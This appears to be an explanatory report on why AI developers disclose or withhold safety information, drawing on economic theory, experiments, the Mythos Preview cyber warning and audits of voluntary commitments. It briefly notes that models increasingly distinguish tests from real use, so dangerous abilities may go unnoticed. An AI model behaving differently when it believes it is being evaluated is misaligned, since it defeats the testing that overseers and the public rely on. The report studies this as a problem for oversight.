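Grossman's argument also requires that buyers can easily check what the seller tells them. Anyone can weigh a diamond or count the oranges in a box. But a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world gives patients nothing to check, and explaining the evidence properly might take four years of medical school. A developer's claim that its model is safe is closer to the doctor's claim than to a claim about a diamond's weight.

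A buyer may learn little from a model's test scores about how it will behave. Bengio and colleagues explain that many benchmarks, or standard tests, fail to measure the ability their designers had in mind, for example because a model can find shortcuts to the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Good scores also do not guarantee good behaviour in use. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

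This stops unraveling at its first step. A developer whose model is more reliable may have no convincing way to prove it, so it cannot set itself apart from the others, and the price that silent developers can charge never starts to fall.

Grossman proposed that sellers who cannot easily prove the quality of their product offer a warranty instead. A carmaker, for example, can offer one against breakdowns, which both it and the buyer can observe. Buyers will then take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. A warranty would suit some AI failures, such as a program that crashes, but not those a person may never discover, such as wrong medical advice from a chatbot. Grossman also assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product, whereas the chance of an AI failure depends heavily on what the customer uses the model for.

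### Buyers who do not suspect the worst

Even where buyers could check a company's claims, unraveling requires them to treat silence as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to show it to another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld information had correctly predicted these reactions.

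If the buyers in the four-model example never learned to distrust silence, they would keep paying $70 for a silent model, and the two worst companies would never disclose. Real AI buyers may learn slowly. A hospital that chooses a new system every few years gets little feedback on whether it interpreted the last seller's silence correctly.

The same thing happens in simpler markets. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on food labels, which found that makers of healthier products tend to disclose nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often do not. Compulsory labels then changed what people bought. This suggests that shoppers cared about the information but had not realized that products without it were likely to be less healthy.

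Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment on how people use information about AI systems. Participants made decisions such as whether a hotel review was deceptive, and in each of ten rounds they could delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems. Some systems were "lemons", economists' term for bad products that buyers cannot tell from good ones. The researchers varied the number of lemons and what participants could see about each system's quality. Some participants saw nothing, and others saw the system's accuracy. One group, in the market with the most lemons, saw both accuracy and data quality.

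Seeing the accuracy score alone improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. But people who saw both scores still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than they would have by always delegating. A company that proves its quality may therefore win fewer customers than the theory predicts. The experiment shows only how buyers use information, because the researchers rather than the sellers decided what to reveal. Participants also had at most two scores to interpret, far fewer than in a typical system card.

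### Companies that do not know their own risks

In the simple version of the theory, every company knows the quality of its product, but AI developers often do not. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and that tests before release cannot cover every way it might fail. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed.

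Companies that know their product is bad can stay silent and be mistaken for companies that don't know. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a theoretical paper, considers a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller discloses good results but stays silent about bad ones, so buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has bad results or inconclusive ones.

The effect can be large even when disclosure is free. Suppose there are eight companies. Four have not tested their models, which are worth $70 on average, and the other four know that theirs are worth $100, $80, $60 and $40. If the companies with the $60 and $40 models stay silent along with the four that have not tested, buyers will value each of these six models at the group's average, about $63. The company with the $60 model would then lose about $3 by disclosing what its model is worth, so it stays silent.

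Silence on some topics is also so common that it hardly distinguishes one company from another. Most companies in the Transparency Index disclosed nothing about the environmental cost of training their models. A customer who notices the gap can think of innocent explanations, such as that nobody measured the figures or that companies do not publish them. Disclosure may also come late. Reuel and colleagues found that OpenAI published its own fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after the model's release, long after customers had decided whether to use it.

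Milgrom's buyer has to be able to tell that the salesman is withholding something, which requires some idea of what the salesman knows. Larkspur, the invented company, left its twelfth safety test out of its system card, and its customers had no reason to suspect that the test existed.

### What happens when buyers ask

A standard list of questions should help with this, because it makes omissions easy to see. American state and local governments have tried one through the GovAI Coalition, which is not the research organisation GovAI. The coalition asks companies that want to sell AI to its members to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions, and it keeps a public registry of the answers.

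Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored the answers in 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Others gave figures that nobody could interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No reported result came from a public dataset.

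The questions exposed the gaps, but many vendors still did not fill them. The interviews suggest this was partly because vendors often treated the FactSheet as marketing, since the registry might be where a customer first saw their product. They also worried that competitors could use public-records laws to read whatever they told a government, and one described its methods as "our edge".

Vendors also could not count on a reward for a detailed answer. Officials and vendors both acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical information, and one official cared whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked. The coalition's reviewers mainly check answers for completeness rather than accuracy.

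Many vendors could not have answered fully in any case, because they build their products on foundation models from other companies and do not know what data went into those models. If a developer does not disclose this information, its business customers cannot pass it on to their own customers. Vendors can also use the developer's silence as an excuse for gaps in their answers.

One vendor, by contrast, said that sharing more with state and local governments had brought better opportunities. Some agencies and vendors used the FactSheet to start a longer conversation, and one official recalled a vendor answering candidly, though imperfectly, because it did not think the questions were a trap. Companies that sell mainly to businesses are also more open, which fits this pattern. The market may reward sellers for being open with customers who can ask follow-up questions, but the public may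 never hear the answers.

The study is limited because all its FactSheets came from vendors dealing with one coalition, the researchers volunteered in that coalition's work, and many of the vendors do not train the models they sell. It also did not measure whether vendors that disclosed more won more contracts, which would be the most direct test of whether the market rewards openness.

### Harm to people who are not customers

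Even if every buyer knew everything about every model and understood it perfectly, companies would still do too little to prevent harm to other people. Economists call such harm an externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer and so is not included in the price.

Imagine a safeguard that would cost a developer $5 million and prevent $20 million of harm, $2 million of it to customers and $18 million to strangers. Customers who cared only about themselves would pay up to $2 million more for the safer model. The developer would lose at least $3 million by adding the safeguard, so it leaves the safeguard out, even though society would be $15 million better off with it. The developer would lose few sales by publishing this calculation, because customers already know that most of the harm would fall on other people.

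Some customers care whether a product harms strangers, and a scandal can embarrass those who don't. But these pressures depend on people connecting the harm to the product. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

They give the example of someone who uses AI to make intimate images of a real person without consent. The victim bears psychological and social costs that the product's price does not reflect. More disclosure to customers could make things worse, because a user who wants such images would want to know which models have weak safeguards.

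Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe other cases. Bias in software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend is more likely to harm the defendants than the authorities that buy the software. A general loss of trust in online information is spread so widely that it would be hard to hold any one company responsible. Future generations may also suffer from decisions companies make today, but they cannot influence those decisions by refusing to buy. Even an immediate and serious harm can be hard to trace, because the model's developer, the business that built an application on the model, the organisation that deployed the application and the user may all have contributed.

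### Why other incentives are weak too

Externalities are common, and other industries have ways of dealing with them. A carmaker that sells faulty brakes can injure pedestrians as well as its customers, but it faces lawsuits, recalls and safety rules. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, identify three main incentives to make products safe: market forces, liability law and regulation. They argue that each appears weaker for AI than for other industries.

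Market forces are weak because customers cannot judge how risky an AI system is. Waiting to see which products fail would be dangerous if a failure were catastrophic or irreversible. Liability is weak when nobody can trace a harm to one company, or when the damage is more than a company or its insurer could pay. Regulation is difficult because officials need detailed technical knowledge and companies can move to another country. Askell and colleagues add a more speculative concern that sudden progress might give one company such a large lead that it no longer had to worry about customers or courts.

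The argument about how safely companies develop AI also applies to openness. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes, or to lose customers over it, can benefit from showing that it has reduced the risk. If it expects neither, publishing a candid report will mostly create problems for it.

Regulation has changed the most since 2019, when few regulations were aimed at AI and the reporting rules in California and the European Union did not yet exist. Liability has changed less, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues still considered it uncertain whether existing law could deal adequately with harm from AI.

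Askell and colleagues qualify their argument in two ways, the first of which concerns speed. Careful testing is most costly when the first company to market gains a lasting advantage, for example by attracting scarce researchers or making it hard for customers to switch. But later companies can learn from the first one's research and mistakes, and may face clearer rules. Some studies find that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. If that is true of AI, companies have less to lose by taking the time to test their models and report the results. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

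Second, Askell and colleagues treat companies as if profit were their only goal. They do not find this plausible, but use it to show what happens in something like the worst case. Many people in companies care about the effects of their work, and motives other than profit will usually favour responsible behaviour. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

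### What developers say about their priorities

Reuel and colleagues provide some evidence of how much these other motives matter. Besides surveying what developers publish about social impact, they interviewed ten people who design or run evaluations of AI models, five of them at companies. One, who works on model design at an American company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". These reasons include two of the three incentives that Askell and colleagues describe, but not a wish to do good for its own sake.

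The topics that developers report on fit this account. Of the seven kinds of social impact in the survey, they report most consistently on sensitive content such as hate speech. An academic interviewee said businesses pay close attention to toxic output because they worry about their reputations. If a shop's chatbot insults a visitor, the shop suffers too, and it will look for a model less likely to insult people. The market does reward testing and disclosure in this case, because harm to someone else also hurts the business using the model.

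The working conditions of people who label data and moderate content affect customers much less, and only about 8% of developers' release reports covered them. An interviewee at a startup called the subject "of the highest importance", so the low figure may not reflect indifference across the industry. Incentives may also be only part of the explanation, because researchers lack reliable methods for assessing these conditions.

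Environmental costs make a better test, since developers used to report them in some detail. On Reuel and colleagues' scale from 0 to 3, the average detail fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The two quarters include only four and eleven models, but reporting also declined overall in the quarters between them. Developers still knew how to measure electricity use, but an interviewee at a Canadian company said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies kept quiet to avoid looking bad.

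Ten interviews cannot establish how common such attitudes are. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, and one researcher chose the quotations to help explain the survey's results. But if companies stay silent to avoid looking bad, they must expect the public to judge an unflattering figure more harshly than silence, and unraveling depends on companies expecting the opposite.

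## How does competition change what companies reveal?

Competition mostly gives AI companies reasons to reveal less. A disclosure can help rivals copy a product. It can also show them how far a company has got, which may lead them to speed up, and expose the company to criticism that silent companies avoid. The only clear competitive reason for openness is that it may win customers who value safety. These effects apply to different kinds of information, so a company with a good reason to keep its training methods secret may have no good reason to hide a failed safety test.

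### Helping rivals copy

OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 is the best-known case of a company withholding information because of competition. Three years earlier, OpenAI had published the size of GPT-3 and described its training data. The GPT-4 technical report gave neither, and also left out the hardware, computing power and training method. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. Google gave the Transparency Index team a similar reason for withholding its compute figures.

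Competition gives companies a sound reason to withhold information about how to build a model. A rival that knows which data and methods worked can skip many failed experiments, and a company has less reason to pay for research if others can use the results at once. But companies often also withhold the results of risk tests, the number of user complaints and the wages of data workers. Competition doesn't justify this, because none of that information would help anyone build a better model. The case for secrecy also weakens as a model ages, so it supports delaying disclosure better than withholding information permanently.

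### Showing rivals how far ahead a company is

Even news with no technical content can change a rival's plans. In 2026, OpenAI started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites the account OpenAI published with its solution in September. Although this case involved a rumour about a mathematical problem rather than a company's disclosure or a product release, it shows that a leading developer will act quickly on signs of someone else's progress.

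Anthropic has used this effect to justify secrecy. In November 2026, it redacted evidence from an outside assessment of how fast its research was accelerating, saying that the evidence could speed up other developers.

News of progress can also lead a rival to abandon the race if it thinks the leader is too far ahead to catch, which gives the leader a reason to advertise its progress. Ding cites two theoretical papers on this possibility, one by Kocourek and Kováč and one by Shao and colleagues. Whether disclosure speeds up competition therefore depends partly on whether rivals think they can still catch up.

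### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

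Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. Instead, it gave access to selected companies and open-source programmers through Project Glasswing. It said this would let them start securing the most important software before similar models became widely available.

Anthropic could not publish most of its evidence because more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes of some of the withheld documents. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it changes if the document changes. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker, so that readers could confirm it had not altered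 the document since April. This method lets a company commit to evidence without revealing it, but until the document is released, readers have to rely on the company's description of what it contains.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling shelters for $100 million to customers you choose. Altman runs one of Anthropic's main competitors, so he had an interest in making the warning look self-serving. Still, a company that had built a similar model and said nothing about it would not have faced this accusation.

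Later tests supported much of the warning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, described it as a step up from earlier models at a time when such abilities were already improving rapidly. The research organisation Epoch AI then compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw.

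The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase may reflect more searching. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, used the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was notably better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were not just hype, though it could not confirm a big jump in every respect.

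Altman's charge could be true even if every technical claim were accurate, because a true warning can also advertise a product. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, thought the risks were credible and the restricted release was a reasonable trade-off. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of the same class for the general public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The release was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it eventually wanted to offer such models widely, once it had better safeguards, although a sceptic could take the short delay as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger.

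OpenAI expanded its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity tools a week after the warning. The programme had been running since February, and Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published benchmark results with the warning, so rivals could learn about its progress directly from those.

### How a warning can speed up a rival

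Ding, of Renmin University of China, wanted to know what a rival would infer from a warning alone, so he left benchmark results out of his model. In the model, a company can prove it has found a danger without directly revealing how advanced its research is.

Suppose the company is Larkspur, the invented developer whose model produced code for disabling hospital computers. Unlike its rival, Larkspur knows whether its tests have found a danger, whether its research is advanced, and how much work it would take to prepare a warning. That work might include having someone validate the evidence and removing details that would help attackers. Larkspur can issue a warning only if it has proof of a danger. If it issues one, hospitals and other defenders protect themselves. The rival sees only whether Larkspur has issued a warning, and then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up, for example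 by starting a training run early.

A warning confirms to the rival that the danger is real, which makes rushing ahead look riskier. It is also evidence that Larkspur's research is advanced, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. The rival has more to gain from speeding up if Larkspur is advanced but can still be caught, so it speeds up only if it thinks this is likely enough to justify the extra risk.

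The following numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- Of the companies that find a danger, 60% are advanced (*q* = 0.6).
- The rival gains from speeding up only if it puts the chance that Larkspur is advanced above 40% (*u* = 0.4).
- If the rival speeds up, Larkspur loses 2 if it is advanced and 1 if it is not (*K_H* = 2 and *K_L* = 1).
- The cost of a warning is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 5 (*C* = 5).
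- Larkspur gains 1.4 from giving a warning. This reward includes its own benefit from preventing an accident and any payment or publicity it receives.

Larkspur warns if the reward exceeds the cost plus its expected loss from the rival's response. If the rival never responded, both kinds of company would warn whenever the cost was below 1.4, which is 28% of the time. Advanced companies would then issue 60% of all warnings, and the rival would want to speed up after each one.

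But if the rival always sped up after a warning, an advanced company would lose 2 by warning and gain only 1.4, so it would stay silent. A less advanced company would still warn when the cost was below 0.4. Every warning would then come from a less advanced company, so the rival would have no reason to speed up, and this pattern could not last either.

In the stable outcome, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced company then expects to lose 1, so it warns if the cost is below 0.4, which happens 8% of the time. A less advanced company expects to lose 0.5 and warns 18% of the time. Advanced companies stay silent more often because they have more to lose, even though their findings are just as dangerous. Advanced companies issue 40% of the warnings, the share at which the rival does equally well by speeding up or keeping to its schedule.

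Real companies do not decide at random, but a company issuing a warning still cannot predict a rival's response if it does not know the rival's cost of speeding up. Ding also considers this case, in which rivals with low costs speed up and those with high costs do not.

Now suppose that a government wants more warnings and adds a subsidy that raises the reward from 1.4 to 2.1.

| | Reward of 1.4 | Reward of 2.1 |
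|---|---|---|
| Advanced companies that warn after finding a danger | 8% | 12% |
| Less advanced companies that warn after finding a danger | 18% | 27% |
| All dangerous findings that lead to a warning | 12% | 18% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Rival's estimate that a company that warned is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| All dangerous findings that lead to a warning and a speed-up | 6% | 13.5% |

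The higher reward attracts more warnings, especially from advanced companies, which at first makes speeding up more attractive to the rival. As the rival speeds up more often, some advanced companies go silent again, until advanced companies' share of the warnings returns to 40%. An official who looked only at the published warnings would see 50% more of them, all true and from the same mix of companies. But the share of dangerous findings that make the rival speed up would have more than doubled.

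A law that required companies to publish every dangerous finding would stop them from staying silent, but it would also remove the selective disclosure that holds the rival back. Advanced companies would then issue 60% of the warnings, and the rival would speed up after every one. Defenders would also hear about every danger, so accidents would become less likely only if their precautions reduced the risk more than the rival's extra haste increased it.

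### When warnings make people safer

Ding finds that voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident if companies get no outside reward for giving them, even though some warnings speed up a rival. Without such a reward, Larkspur benefits from a warning only because it lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt the company. Larkspur would therefore spend money on preparing a warning and accept stronger competition only if it expected the defenders' precautions to reduce the risk by more than the rival's haste increased it.

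A subsidy weakens this reasoning because Larkspur might issue a warning just to get the money. In Ding's numerical example, unsubsidised warnings reduce the chance of an accident by about 0.02 percentage points. The best subsidy nearly doubles that reduction because companies issue useful warnings they would otherwise withhold. A much larger subsidy makes the rival speed up so often that the warnings increase the risk.

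Publicity counts as an outside reward too. If Altman was right that the Mythos warning worked as marketing, Ding's result does not guarantee that the warning made people safer, though it may have. The result also depends on Larkspur suffering from the same accidents as everyone else. If a warning mainly protects Larkspur's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people, Larkspur may issue warnings that increase the total risk.

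A confidential channel can reduce the problem. Suppose Larkspur can tell defenders about the danger without its rival finding out. This reaches fewer defenders, so the reward is 1.2 rather than 1.4. An advanced company that chooses confidentiality gives up 0.2, but one that warns publicly loses 2 if the rival speeds up. It will therefore choose confidentiality if the chance of that is above 10%. If all advanced companies did so, only less advanced ones would issue public warnings, and the rival would stop responding to them, which would lead advanced companies to warn publicly again. The chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning therefore settles at 10%, down from 50%.

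Companies report more when they have less to fear. The share of dangerous findings that reach defenders rises from 12% to about 25%, and the share that companies announce publicly rises from 12% to about 17%. Partnership on AI's concern that private disclosure leaves the public uninformed therefore does not always apply, at least in this model. In Ding's own example, adding a confidential channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. This result depends on the channel not leaking and on the defenders it reaches acting on what they hear. Companies would not use a channel that reached too few defenders, because they would prefer to accept the competitive risk of a public warning.

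These results all assume a single rival that correctly understands the odds and would keep to its planned schedule if it heard nothing. They also assume that the rival can still catch up with an advanced company, that an advanced company loses more if the rival tries, and that the evidence of danger is conclusive. If rivals differ in their costs of speeding up, a higher reward slightly raises their estimate of the chance that the company is advanced, instead of leaving it unchanged. When the reward is very small, the model also allows an outcome in which nobody issues a warning, though Ding rejects it using a standard test of which beliefs are reasonable.

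Ding did not estimate any of the numbers in his theoretical model from the behaviour of real AI companies. The model shows how a safety warning could speed up a rival, but not how often this happens. Ding suggests measuring this by comparing what rivals do after a warning with the schedules they already had. Researchers would also need confidential records of findings companies chose not to publish.

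### When rivals publish the same measure

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but that the urgency of agreeing on shared safety measures outweighed the concern. He proposed that developers use text-prediction performance to set common limits, and not exceed each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

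The measure can be expressed as perplexity or pretraining loss, and lower is better. OpenAI gave figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, using a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Within two days, researchers at METR had used those figures to estimate how much OpenAI's progress had accelerated, and its rivals could do the same. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

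OpenAI received praise rather than criticism for what it revealed, and its competitors came under pressure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for sharing the figures even though this harmed its own interests, and called on Anthropic, Google and others to do the same. He also quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who thanked Pachocki and added, "More than Anthropic did!"

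Anthropic published its own record twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which described this as "responding in kind". Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said his reason was that he was eager to work on shared measures. Nothing shows whether public pressure also mattered, but the exchange resembles unraveling in one respect, because Anthropic's silence became more noticeable once a rival had published.

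The two sets of figures do not show which company is ahead. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that the scales are not comparable because each company tests its models on its own code. How a model divides text into pieces can also affect its score. Mowshowitz considers these obstacles to comparison acceptable at first, since the change in one company's scores over time matters most. OpenAI also acknowledged that its sample of code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve came from how the company measured progress.

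Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Anthropic objects that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to rely more on this later stage, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods. A company might then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

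Openness can still be less of a competitive disadvantage when rivals publish the same measure. A company that discloses alone gives its rivals information and gets none back, but when both disclose, each learns about the other. Ding mentions a theoretical paper by Baik and Kim in which two competing firms both commit to revealing their research spending. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have published their records only once, and either could stop if its next figures looked worse or revealed too much.

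### Can companies compete on safety?

A company might also disclose more because customers prefer safer products. IBM, for example, has discussed the training data of its Granite models in its advertising. Anthropic presents safety as a selling point in its prospectus for investors. Altman also assumes in his complaint that a frightening warning can bring in customers.

Project Glasswing shows how safety and sales can support each other. According to Epoch AI, the web browser maker Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, and the cloud provider AWS said the model helped strengthen some of its best-tested systems. These companies could test the model on their own software and benefit from what it found. Their tests showed them how useful it was for security work, but not whether Anthropic had adequate safeguards against misuse by others.

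OpenAI has described safety as a competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Executives have an interest in making a pause sound like a sacrifice, and a reputation for caution might help the company later. But if customers rewarded caution quickly and generously, a pause would not put the company at a disadvantage.

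Experiments with simplified races suggest that companies may match each other's caution or recklessness. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development is faster and pays more in each round. The player who is ahead at the end wins a large prize but may lose everything, and the risk grows with the number of times that player chose unsafe development. A player who finishes behind does not face this risk.

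In Domingos and Han's theoretical version of the game, the most common strategy was to always develop unsafely when the highest possible chance of losing everything was 10%, to start unsafely and then copy the opponent when it was 60%, and to start safely and then copy the opponent when it was 90%. When people played the game, Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the two higher levels of risk. In an exploratory analysis, they linked unsafe choices to the opponent's last move, the player's own first move and whether the player was ahead or behind. Pham and colleagues had AI models play as well, and the models did not share a strategy.

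This is weak evidence about real companies, because the game is far simpler than the AI industry. It has no customers, so it cannot show whether a safer company would win more business. It does suggest that one company's caution could encourage another's, and that companies have more reason to be careful when an accident would hurt them too.

Companies are most likely to compete on safety when their customers would suffer the harm and can check the companies' claims. This competition does little to protect a hospital if an attacker shuts it down using a model the hospital never bought.

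## Do AI companies keep their voluntary promises?

AI companies keep their voluntary promises inconsistently, and the public often cannot tell which ones they have kept. In the most comprehensive study so far, researchers found public evidence for only about half of what 16 companies had promised the White House. Google has also released a leading model weeks before publishing its safety report, and Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their own policies.

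A promise that rivals make together could ease the competitive pressure against openness, because no company would have to disclose or slow down alone. But that works only if each company expects the others to keep their word.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study AI's risks to society and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. They intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues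 took effect.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original text. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the passage described. One indicator was whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse. Only Google and the startup Inflection earned that point, which required a company to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

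The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13.3%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments were closer to what it was already doing.

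Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92.2%. That average overstates their performance, because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and so had little to label. But the eight that did still averaged 83.9%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of them follow a shared industry standard for recording where a piece of content came from.

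The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. The second-lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk the commitments listed.

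### What the scores can and cannot show

The study's main limit is that it scores only public evidence, so a promise kept in private counts as unkept. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well and say little about how, partly because the details could help a thief. Its score of zero would then mean only that the public cannot confirm the protection. Some zeros also went to companies that mostly do not develop models and may have had few weights to guard.

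This excuse is weaker for the commitment to reward people who report flaws. A reward only encourages outsiders to look for flaws if they know about it, so a scheme that nobody can find is of little use even if it exists. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Nor does a point show that the promise made a difference, because the company might have done the same without it.

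Much of the difficulty in judging whether companies keep their promises comes from wording so vague that a company can hardly break a promise and nobody can prove it was kept. The two researchers who scored each indicator agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions, a lower rate than in the 2025 Transparency Index. They found it hard to say, for instance, what would count as "advancing privacy".

In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* instead asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on testing and labelling, but less on sharing information, reporting to the public and rewarding outsiders. Both checks found companies doing better on technical work than on opening themselves to scrutiny.

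### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 is a clearer test, because outsiders could see when the model and its safety reports were published. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes three earlier promises by Google to publish such reports. In the 2023 White House commitments, Google agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on major new models. It then accepted a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies that called for public reporting. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also required companies to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks.

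Anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free from 25 March 2025, but Google published nothing about its safety tests that day. In early April, a Google executive said the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. On 16 April, three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card that did not mention outside testing. On 28 April it added that there had been "third party external testers", without naming them. It published a longer report in June.

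In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they asked Google for three things:

- a definition of deployment as the moment the public can use a model
- a fixed timetable for publishing safety evaluations
- the names of the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests

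Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It told TIME that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model, but that the institute had received it only after the March release. The public learned of the government's role five months late, from a press statement.

Whether Google broke its word depends partly on which promise is in question. None of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote gives a deadline for publishing a report, so Google could argue that a late report still counted. PauseAI says only that the delay violated the spirit of the promise to assess risks before release. PauseAI has a stronger case on outside testing, because Google did not answer when reporters asked whether government evaluators had examined the model.

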